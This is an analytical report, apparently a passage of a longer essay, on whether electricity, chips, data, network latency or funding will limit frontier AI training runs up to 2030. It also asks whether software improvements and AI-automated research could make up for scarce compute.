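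On the supply side, American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would hold a third of that and could devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives 8 gigawatts spread over several sites.

Supply has grown faster than forecast. The central path implies about 55 gigawatts of American data centres by November 2026, and Cleanview counted 65, with another 58 under construction. The two figures use different methods, but if developers finish half of that construction, the total will pass the forecast for 2030. The forecast for AI's share was much too low. It assumed 47% annual growth from 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023, which gives 6.5 by the end of 2025. By then, manufacturers had sold enough AI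 chips worldwide to draw about 30 gigawatts.

The assumption about training time looks weaker. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, suggests that training runs may stop getting longer, and cites reports that they have settled at around two months. Developers don't want to spend most of a year training a model while methods and chips improve. If runs don't become three times longer, the 2030 run needs 17 gigawatts instead of 6. More efficient chips offset part of that increase. The 2024 study assumed efficiency would rise by 28% a year, but leading chips have improved by about 40% a year, which compounds to 7.5-fold over six years instead of fourfold. With both corrections, the run needs about 9 gigawatts, slightly more than the central estimate of the power one company could obtain.

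### The chip estimate

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s each, they would finish in about 290 days, or half that time with 8-bit numbers. In the Epoch AI study's median forecast, the best-supplied developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training, five times as many as the run would need.

That forecast assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30–100% a year, in line with plans for packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these rates mean that new computing capacity would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the forecast has held up well so far.

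Epoch AI's study was less accurate about where the shortage would appear. In 2024, Nvidia's H100s used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for 5-nanometre wafers, and Epoch AI expected AI chips to take about a fifth of the most advanced wafers through 2030. It thought AI chips might take over TSMC's best production lines but left that possibility out of its main forecast. By 2026, AI chips were taking nearly 60% of 3-nanometre output.

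Growth in computing capacity after 2027 looks harder to sustain than it did in 2024, because once AI companies have most of the wafers, their supply can only grow as fast as the factories do. Epoch AI estimated that factory output would grow 5–20% a year, or 27% if TSMC invested much more. Even at 27%, with chips getting 44% faster each year, the computing capacity added each year would be only 1.8 times that added the year before.

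Training runs have been able to grow faster than the supply of chips because each uses only a small part of it. Epoch AI's later report estimates that the largest run occupies about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Training compute grows 4–5-fold a year and total capacity 2.3-fold, so this share roughly doubles every year. At that rate, it would rise from 2.5% in 2025 to 26% in early 2029. The 2024 study's best guess is that a single run could get at most 26%. Training for longer would postpone reaching that limit, but after that the largest run could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

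The later report nevertheless projects runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, half the earlier figure. This only weakly confirms the earlier estimate, because Epoch AI produced both and arrived at the second mostly by extending the trend in training compute and looking for reasons it might break. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest run in late 2026 should be about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The LessWrong post on model sizes gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a current model, which is almost exactly on trend, but no developer has confirmed it.

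### Running out of data

A larger model needs more text to learn from. By a common rule from the Chinchilla study, a developer gets the best result from a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is about six times parameters times tokens, so

> training compute ≈ 0.3 × (tokens)²

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. It also counted roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which add about 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. This conversion is very rough, since published methods imply anything from 2 to 290 tokens per image, and no one knows how much a model learns about reasoning from video. Data therefore has the widest range of the four limits.

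Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post, that text will run out sooner because developers now favour mixture-of-experts designs, which need less compute but more data to reach a given quality. For a model that uses one in 32 of its parameters for each token, he suggests that 240 tokens per active parameter may be best. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 2,800 trillion. The largest disclosed datasets when he wrote held 36 and 40 trillion tokens.

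Developers can train on the same text more than once. Nesov cites experiments in which repeating a dataset up to five times was nearly as good as having five times as much text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. One reader pointed out that those experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A dataset of 40 trillion may already explain the same facts many times in different words, so repeating it could help less. Another commenter replied that the alternative to repetition is often bad text, which can do more harm.

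In its later report, Epoch AI accepts that developers might exhaust good public text before 2027 but doesn't expect this to stop growth, because models can generate their own training examples, especially for reasoning. The 2024 study illustrates how much compute this could take. In its example, a model writes training data for a successor trained with ten times as much compute, reasoning at length to improve the data. Producing the data then takes about as much compute as training on it. A developer with chips and power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could spend only about half of that on training the new model, so a shortage of text would increase the need for chips and electricity.

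### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Communication delay sets a limit even for a developer with unlimited chips, power and data. Training is a long series of updates. In each one, the chips process a group of tokens called a batch, calculate how every parameter should change, and combine their results. The next update starts from the changed parameters, so it can't begin until the chips finish.

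The calculation within each update also runs in sequence, forward through the network's layers and then back, with each layer working on the output of the one before. Dividing a layer's arithmetic among more chips shortens each chip's computation, but the chips still need a few microseconds to start the calculation and exchange results.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* puts this delay at about 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication. A network with 100 layers, each needing two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, performs 400 in sequence, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can be trained on 8.6 quadrillion tokens, which suits a model of 430 trillion parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training it takes about 2 ×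 10³¹ FLOP, and a larger run cannot finish in three months even with more chips.

Larger batches would raise the limit, since more tokens would go through in each update. But a batch serves to estimate which way the parameters should move, and once that estimate is good enough, extra tokens add little. An approximate formula is

> progress per update = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

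At the critical batch size, an update makes half the maximum possible progress. A batch ten times as large achieves 91% of that maximum, so the developer uses ten times the computation for 1.8 times the progress.

Efficiency falls long before training runs reach the absolute limit. In the paper's simulations of three-month runs on H100s, chips began to spend much more time waiting for data at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The paper sets this threshold where the chips' share of peak speed drops below 80% of the share a single chip can sustain. Beyond that point, extra chips still speed up training, but each one contributes less. On the fourfold trend, the largest runs would reach this threshold around the end of 2028, and the 2030 target is ten times higher.

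Better networks can raise that threshold above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In the simulations, cutting every delay tenfold raises it to 10²⁹ FLOP, connecting all the chips as fast as those inside one server raises it to 4 × 10²⁹, and doing both raises it to 5 × 10³¹. The simulated servers held eight chips, whereas Nvidia's newer racks join 72, so 2 × 10²⁸ is probably too low for current equipment.

The assumption about batch size matters even more. The main simulations assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported growth closer to the cube root, which would move the efficiency threshold to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The paper describes this as optimistic. Wider networks with fewer layers would also help, according to the paper, but few researchers have studied how much quality such networks lose.

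The Epoch AI study reached a similar absolute limit from different assumptions. It allowed nine months of training and batches of 60 million tokens, a rumoured figure for GPT-4, but assumed longer delays. If training compute reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030 and continued to grow fourfold a year, it would hit a limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in about 2034.

### Training across several sites

Spreading a training run over several regions lets a developer use several power grids, but the sites must exchange results after every update. In its study, Epoch AI estimates a delay of 110 milliseconds per update for sites on an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop. With that delay, a 300-day run could make 240 million updates, and with batches of 60 million tokens it could reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI therefore doesn't consider distance a serious obstacle.

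That conclusion depends heavily on batch size. With batches of 4 million tokens, as in the data-movement paper's example, the same calculation gives only about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This barely covers the 2030 target, and a two-month run would fall far short of it. Sites a few hundred kilometres apart would have much shorter delays.

The connection must also carry enough data. Exchanging the updates for a 16-trillion-parameter model through one large 2024 network switch would take about five seconds, which limits a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to raise this limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030 by installing many switches and fibres in parallel, which cost little compared with the chips.

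### What the largest machine would need

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examines existing machines rather than estimating limits. Its dataset covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, an estimated 10–20% of the world's total capacity. Among the leading machines, the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, while hardware cost grew 1.9-fold and power doubled.

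If those trends held, the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, plus about $90 billion for the buildings. It would be as fast as 20 million H100s, the number required for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the two studies describe roughly the same machine.

Pilz and colleagues then asked whether anyone could build it. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of yearly production by then, depending on how fast production grows. OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to spend up to $500 billion over four years on their Stargate project, so $200 billion for one machine seemed possible. But 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, far more than any existing industrial site used. They concluded that electricity would probably be the main constraint and that developers would respond by spreading training over several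 sites, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4.5.

So far the power trend has continued. The projection was 600 megawatts in June 2026 and one gigawatt in June 2027, and xAI's Colossus 2 had reached about 946 megawatts by September 2026. If the record kept doubling every 13 months, the rate Pilz and colleagues found, it would reach 9 gigawatts in early 2030, or in mid-2029 at the ten-month doubling seen since mid-2024. Both dates assume that utilities and turbine makers can supply that much power to one site. In its study, Epoch AI considered up to 5 gigawatts feasible at a single site by 2030 and more than 10 unlikely.

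### Chips or electricity in late 2026

Published evidence supports both answers to the question of which is scarcer.

| Date | Evidence | Scarcer input |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 | Electricity, then chips |
| April 2025 | Pilz and colleagues' projection to 2030 | Electricity |
| March 2026 | Chiam and colleagues rank processor wafers first and memory second | Chips |
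| 2026 | Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 33 gigawatts short by 2028, even with on-site power | Electricity |
| October 2026 | ASML expects to fall short of demand for its machines in 2027 and 2028 | Chips |
| October 2026 | NextDC must wait until 2028 for more power at a Melbourne site | Electricity |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says demand exceeds supply | Chips |

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different dates and places. Forecasts that electricity will be the first limit mostly concern 2028 to 2030, and often a single enormous site. The evidence that chips are the first limit comes mostly from orders that manufacturers can't fill now. Those orders are imperfect evidence, because a customer may order chips for a building that won't have power when they arrive.

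A rough estimate suggests that there is little spare supply of either chips or power. The computing capacity that manufacturers add has grown 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.4-fold, so the power that new chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year. All the chips sold by the end of 2025 need 30 gigawatts. If growth continues at that rate, chips sold in 2026 would need another 24 gigawatts and those sold in 2027 another 43. Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth in its next financial year is consistent with this, since the power needed per dollar spent on chips has stayed about the same.

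The United States hosted about three quarters of the capacity in the data Pilz and colleagues collected. That share of the 2027 chips would need about 32 gigawatts. Developers there started building 38 gigawatts of data centres in the year to November 2026, most of which should open by early 2028. Some of those buildings are not for AI and some will be late. With numbers this close, a few months' delay at the chip factories or the power plants could change whether chips or power is in short supply.

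Which limit is reached first also varies between buyers. Chinese developers are short of chips because of export controls. In Melbourne and at Oracle's New Mexico campus, the obstacle is electricity. A large cloud company with long-term contracts for memory may have chips on the way but no powered building to put them in, while a smaller rival that has such a building can't get an allocation of chips. Laboratories that rent their computing capacity may learn that it will be late without learning why.

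Chips sitting in storage or in finished halls without electricity suggest a power shortage, while powered halls with empty racks suggest a chip shortage. But companies have little reason to publish how much of either they have, and chips can also sit idle for other reasons. Some training pauses in 2026, including a two-week pause that OpenAI described in *Path to Astra*, were for safety.

Prices are a relatively easy way to tell whether power or chips are scarcer. When power is scarcer, buyers pay a large premium for sites that already have it, and they replace old chips early because new ones do more computation with the same power. When chips are scarcer, buyers run old ones for longer and bid up the price of new ones. Comparing the premium for a powered site with the premium for early chip delivery is more useful than looking at the electricity price alone, because electricity is a small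 part of the total cost.

By this test, chips looked like the tighter limit worldwide in late 2026. Memory makers have been able to demand large deposits and much higher prices, and developers can't avoid a worldwide wafer shortage by building elsewhere, as they can with a regional power shortage. Electricity supply still determines where many of the chips go, and it is the more likely limit for a developer who wants several gigawatts at one site.

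### When the money stops growing

Funding can limit training compute even when enough chips and power are available. Nesov thinks limited funding will slow the growth of training compute after about 2028 or 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. He compares the largest training systems at two-year intervals.

| Year | Training system | Speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | Cost |
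|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | Not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | Not given | $770 billion |

Computing speed grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computation contributed only about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending contributed the rest. Nesov considers spending of $140 billion barely plausible for 2028 and $770 billion out of reach for 2030 without much more capable AI. If spending stopped growing in 2028, compute would increase by only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

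His argument is less pessimistic about 2030 than it sounds. He calculates that the 2028 system could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about four times the amount on Epoch AI's trend for that year. Two more years of growth at 1.4-fold a year would bring this to 10²⁹, the figure in *AI in 2030*. So if developers do build the $140 billion system, the funding limit mostly affects the 2030s. One commenter under the post thought the largest site of 2028 was more likely to be 2 gigawatts than 5, which would delay the whole timeline by a year or more.

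One reader objected that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink once spending stopped growing, so each dollar would buy more chips. Nesov replied that removing the margin entirely might cut the cost of a training system by 60%, which would save less than three of the 22 years. The same reader also estimated growth from the supply side, multiplying 1.3-fold annual growth in chip production by 1.2-fold annual growth in hardware efficiency to get about 1.56-fold growth a year. Nesov accepted a similar rate after allowing for the largest companies to grow gradually richer, and moved his date from 2050 to 2045.

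Another objection is that the slowdown could be worse, because chip designers pay for research out of their sales. If sales stopped growing, chips might improve more slowly too. Nesov agreed that this was possible but thought the long-run trend in price and performance was still the best guide, because people have rarely been able to predict what would sustain it.

The most important question is whether AI will earn enough to justify the spending. In its later report, Epoch AI notes that the revenue of leading laboratories had been roughly tripling each year, and that at this rate it would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Nesov doubted that AI would justify larger budgets, partly because experiments from early 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The trained models did better than the models they started from when given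 one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more when given up to several hundred attempts. Epoch AI is more optimistic, and reports that models continue to improve as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

Spending in 2026 shows no sign yet of reaching the limit. Anthropic, for example, is spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. Over a five-year life, a $140 billion system would cost $28 billion a year and a $770 billion system $154 billion a year, ignoring interest, electricity and the owner's profit. The larger figure is about four times what Anthropic now spends, and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic would still need capacity to serve its customers, and an investor would have to put up the $770 billion before receiving any rent.

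If funding levels off, training runs would reach the other limits later. Growing 1.4-fold a year from 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, the largest runs wouldn't reach the communication limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP until the mid-2040s.

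## Whether better software can make up for scarce chips and power

If the supply of chips and electricity stopped growing because of shortages, politics or a lack of money, developers would still have their existing machines, and researchers would keep looking for better methods. Effective compute could therefore keep rising without new chips.

### What software could deliver alone

If training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or about 21,000-fold in four years. If training compute stops growing but software keeps improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 81-fold in four years. Without better software, fourfold annual growth in training compute would take a little over three years to produce the same gain.

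*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses more generous figures from early 2025. In these figures, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and improvements in pre-training and post-training methods each bring a threefold gain. Without the growth in compute, the combined gain would still be ninefold a year, although the post-training figure is an estimate that Anthropic did not explain.

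These rates come from years when the number of chips was also growing fast, so they probably overstate what software could do alone. In the comparison of transformers with the older LSTM design, about half of the software gain between 2017 and 2025 depended on larger training runs. If a threefold yearly gain were halved on a logarithmic scale, it would fall to 1.7-fold, and the gain over four years would be ninefold instead of 81-fold. Developers could postpone this loss by moving chips from other work to training, because the largest run uses only a few per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

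### The rebound effect

Better software also makes trained models cheaper to run. This may not reduce the demand for chips, because people find more uses for something when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the effect is large enough to increase total consumption, it is called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

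> total compute = number of uses × compute per use

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for each answer to a tenth. If people then ask for 5 times as many answers, total compute halves, but if they ask for 20 times as many, it doubles.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that markets will use the energy that AI saves for further growth unless governments intervene. They accept that AI can save energy elsewhere. For example, they estimate that finding the best routes for the world's 40,000 large cargo ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computation and save tens of thousands of tons of fuel. The paper's curves illustrate the argument about growth and are not fitted to data.

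AI's recent history looks like a strong rebound effect. The cost of reaching a given test score has fallen several-fold a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their spending on compute three- or fourfold a year. But models also gained new abilities in that time, so lower costs explain only part of the growth in use.

With a fixed stock of chips, total compute can't rise. Extra demand would push up the price of chip time until the least valuable uses were no longer worth running. Better software would get more useful work from each chip, but chips could stay just as scarce.

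### Why software research needs chips

A rebound can also happen inside a laboratory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Running those models uses chips that could otherwise run experiments to test new methods. The paper also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments, and similar estimates for Chinese companies.

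AI systems may soon supply far more research labour than human staff can. The compute-bottleneck argument is that most of this extra labour will be wasted if scarce compute keeps the number of experiments from growing, because researchers still have to test their ideas, and many methods that work in small models fail in large ones. The opposing argument is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones.

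Economists describe how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If it stays constant and both inputs have equal weight, research effort is

> research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, each measured relative to its starting level. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

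If K stays at 1 and L rises to 100, research effort at σ = 0.5 (where ρ is −1) is 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 100), or 1.98. A hundred times as many researchers therefore achieve only about twice as much. At σ = 1 they achieve 10 times as much.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
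| 0.83 | 5.9 | 29 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 35 | None |

The value 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's GATE simulation, and 0.83 is the top of GATE's range. When the value is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits research effort, however many researchers there are. But if it is only slightly below 1, the limit is high enough to allow a large acceleration before research effort reaches it.

The result also depends on the weight given to labour. At σ = 0.5, raising that weight from 50% to 90% increases the result from 2 to 9, and lowering it to 10% reduces the result to 1.1. Progress may also grow more slowly than research effort. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, doubling the effort less than doubles the total gain.

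### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that a company keeps its research costs as low as possible, so when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, it buys more compute per employee. How strongly it responds reveals the elasticity:

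> ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Across 27 yearly observations, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, so when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute can easily replace each other, and a shortage of chips would not slow research much.

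Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as the best ones, since researchers may need to test ideas at that scale. If a company's research compute and its models both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

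The estimates conflict because they depend on whether compute is priced per FLOP or per experiment. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Relative to wages, each FLOP was getting cheaper, so the growing share suggests that companies were replacing labour with compute. But a full-size experiment was getting more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If companies spent a growing share on compute even as experiments became more expensive, they probably can't replace it with labour.

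The data can't show which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year, although the second estimate is supposed to show how companies responded to changes in the cost of experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which guarantees a closer fit. The assumed ratio of a third is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of the total.

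The first estimate is based on better data, but also on the assumption that a FLOP of research is equally useful whatever the size of the models under study. Whitfill and Wu point out that if this were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. Neither estimate reliably predicts what would happen if labour grew 100-fold while compute stayed the same, because no company in the data experienced that.

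### How much compute past inventions took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, MIRI researcher Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the FLOP used to train every model in its experiments, and recorded the total speed of the chips used in them.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in experiments | Speed of chips (trillion FLOP/s) |
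|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Reorders a calculation to move less data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training across the memory of many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

These amounts are small by current standards. One H100 could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper in a little over a day.

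Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute. About half would have been possible if no project could use more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half would also have been possible if no project could use more than eight H100s, or roughly 8,000 trillion FLOP/s. The two limits exclude different innovations. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these still needed many chips for a short test. ZeRO, for example, would meet the limit on FLOP but not the one on chips.

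The counts leave out a lot of computation. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and a company may use far more computation to confirm that a method works in large models than its inventors used to develop it. Barnett's list also excludes post-training and the secret methods of closed laboratories. On the other hand, the counts may overstate how much computation the research needed, because researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully.

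Counting inventions also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. The transformer was among the inventions that took the fewest resources to develop, but it brought most of its benefit only in much larger training runs.

Excluding innovations that required negligible computation, the compute needed per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if the trend continues, the median innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A low cap on compute would make that a severe problem, but a freeze at today's supply would not, because the one-gigawatt site in the earlier example performs 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour. At the same growth rate, the median would not reach 10²⁷ FLOP until about 2035. On this evidence, a freeze would slow software research gradually, mainly by limiting how many large experiments a laboratory could run at once.

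### Whether AI can choose better experiments

The substitution formula treats research labour as a quantity, but a better researcher may also get more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this ability in 20 AI models. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or improving an existing model, and gave each attempt 40 hours of computation on a single H100. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. On each task, they compared the models with the best of at least two human experts, who worked under the same rules.

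If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

In the substitution formula, such a multiplier increases K. At σ = 0.5, 100 times the labour with the same experiments doubles research effort. If the new researchers also get 2.3 times as much from each hour of computation, research effort rises to 4.5 times its original level. Better judgement could therefore ease the bottleneck even if experiments remain essential.

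However, the tasks are far smaller than laboratory research. Forty hours on an H100 is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a twenty-millionth of the largest training runs, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback. A multiplier of 2 also means that a model finishes in half the time on the same chip, not that it needs half as many chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored speed and compared only final scores with the experts', they found no recent acceleration. The models' results have doubled relative to the experts' only every 14.6 months since 2023, so recent models mostly reach good answers sooner.

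An earlier test suggests that compute may not yet be what limits AI systems that do research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports giving OpenAI's Codex system eight H100s instead of slower graphics chips for the same research problems. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to poor experiment design. If so, compute will become the bottleneck only as these systems overcome their weakness in designing experiments.

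### Feedback from automated research

As AI systems do more of the research, a feedback loop forms. Better software produces more capable models, which improve the software further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could keep accelerating without more chips or people. In their model, the condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

> return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1

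They estimate the return to research by comparing growth rates. Software efficiency and research resources have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They take the last number from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, which makes the number 6.5 in the units of their model. The middle number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by at least 15%.

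No one has measured that effect directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They combine this difference with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, but also that the benefit of each extra point is increasing.

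This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Ho's best guess is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If it does, and research resources still only triple, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the engineers' 9% would be enough. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would amount to 2–4% per point over the same range, below either threshold.

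Even a loop that passes the test may not last. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one. Making that stage 100 times as efficient reduces the total by just under half, and further improvements to it save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect short-lived bursts of progress like this, because AI will probably automate some research sooner than the rest. They also describe a slower loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. A freeze in chip supply would stop that loop.

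Tadepalli models the same question with chips and human researchers fixed. He distinguishes capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, meaning the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and can't run any more AI researchers than before.

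On Tadepalli's central figures, capability has a return of 3.45 and efficiency a return of 1.07, and progress accelerates only if both exceed 1. To test the uncertainty, he drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an acceleration. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

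The model leaves out experiments, so it can't be used to answer the compute-bottleneck argument. Tadepalli gets a return of 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth by growth in laboratory staff, which was about 2.4-fold a year. If research resources as a whole grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return would be 0.84 and progress would slow down. The estimate is so close to 1 that whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on what is counted as an input.

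Better software also takes time to develop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) accounts for the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. If each gain leads to another twice as large six months later, gains can at most double every six months, however many researchers work in parallel.

Burtsev adds a condition for physical limits:

> compute required for a level of ability ≤ compute that the infrastructure supports

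He places artificial general intelligence and superintelligence at two points on an invented scale, and assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute. He also assumes that capacity grows by about 28% a year. All the numbers are illustrative, and he doesn't present the results as forecasts.

The result depends on headroom, the ratio of available to required compute when software is ready for the first level. With a headroom of 8, infrastructure delays neither level. At 2, it delays the second level, and at 0.75 it delays both. In the case with a headroom of 2, capacity has to grow 50-fold to reach the second level, which takes about 16 years at the assumed rate, while the software would be ready in 12. At the recent growth rate of 2.3-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes less than five years. If capacity didn't grow, AI in these scenarios would stop at the level existing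 chips could support, because Burtsev assumes that the compute needed for a given level doesn't fall over time.

### Forethought's distant ceilings

Forethought has estimated how much further software, chip technology and chip production could go before reaching physical limits. It measures this room for growth in orders of magnitude of effective compute and ignores laws, costs and diminishing returns.

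| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | 5 to match human learning, plus 4 to 10 beyond it |
| Chip technology | 2 to 6 | 2 with present transistors, 6 near Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, times 3,000 times the energy |
| Chip production using all the Sun's output | 9 more | About a billion times the energy available on Earth |

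Forethought's software estimate starts by comparing the computation in a human lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10²⁴ FLOP, with the 10²⁹ FLOP it projected for training GPT-6. It made that projection in March 2025 by extending the growth between earlier GPT models, so the figure doesn't describe the GPT-6 models that OpenAI later released. If a person learns as much as the projected model would, they do so with 100,000 times less computation, which gives the first 5 orders of magnitude in the estimate.

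Both steps are guesses. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP could match a person, the gap would be 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5. The remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are even less certain. Forethought takes them from an earlier study of how much better a learning system could be than a brain, given that people spend little of their lives in focused study and that evolution had to work within biological limits. The figure of 12 is the middle of the resulting range, 9 to 15.

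To estimate how far chip production could grow, Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1–0.3% and assumed it could rise 100-fold, to 10–30%. That starting point is out of date. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would use nearly 1% of the world's electricity if they ran at full load all year, so growth to 10–30% would now be only a 10- to 30-fold increase.

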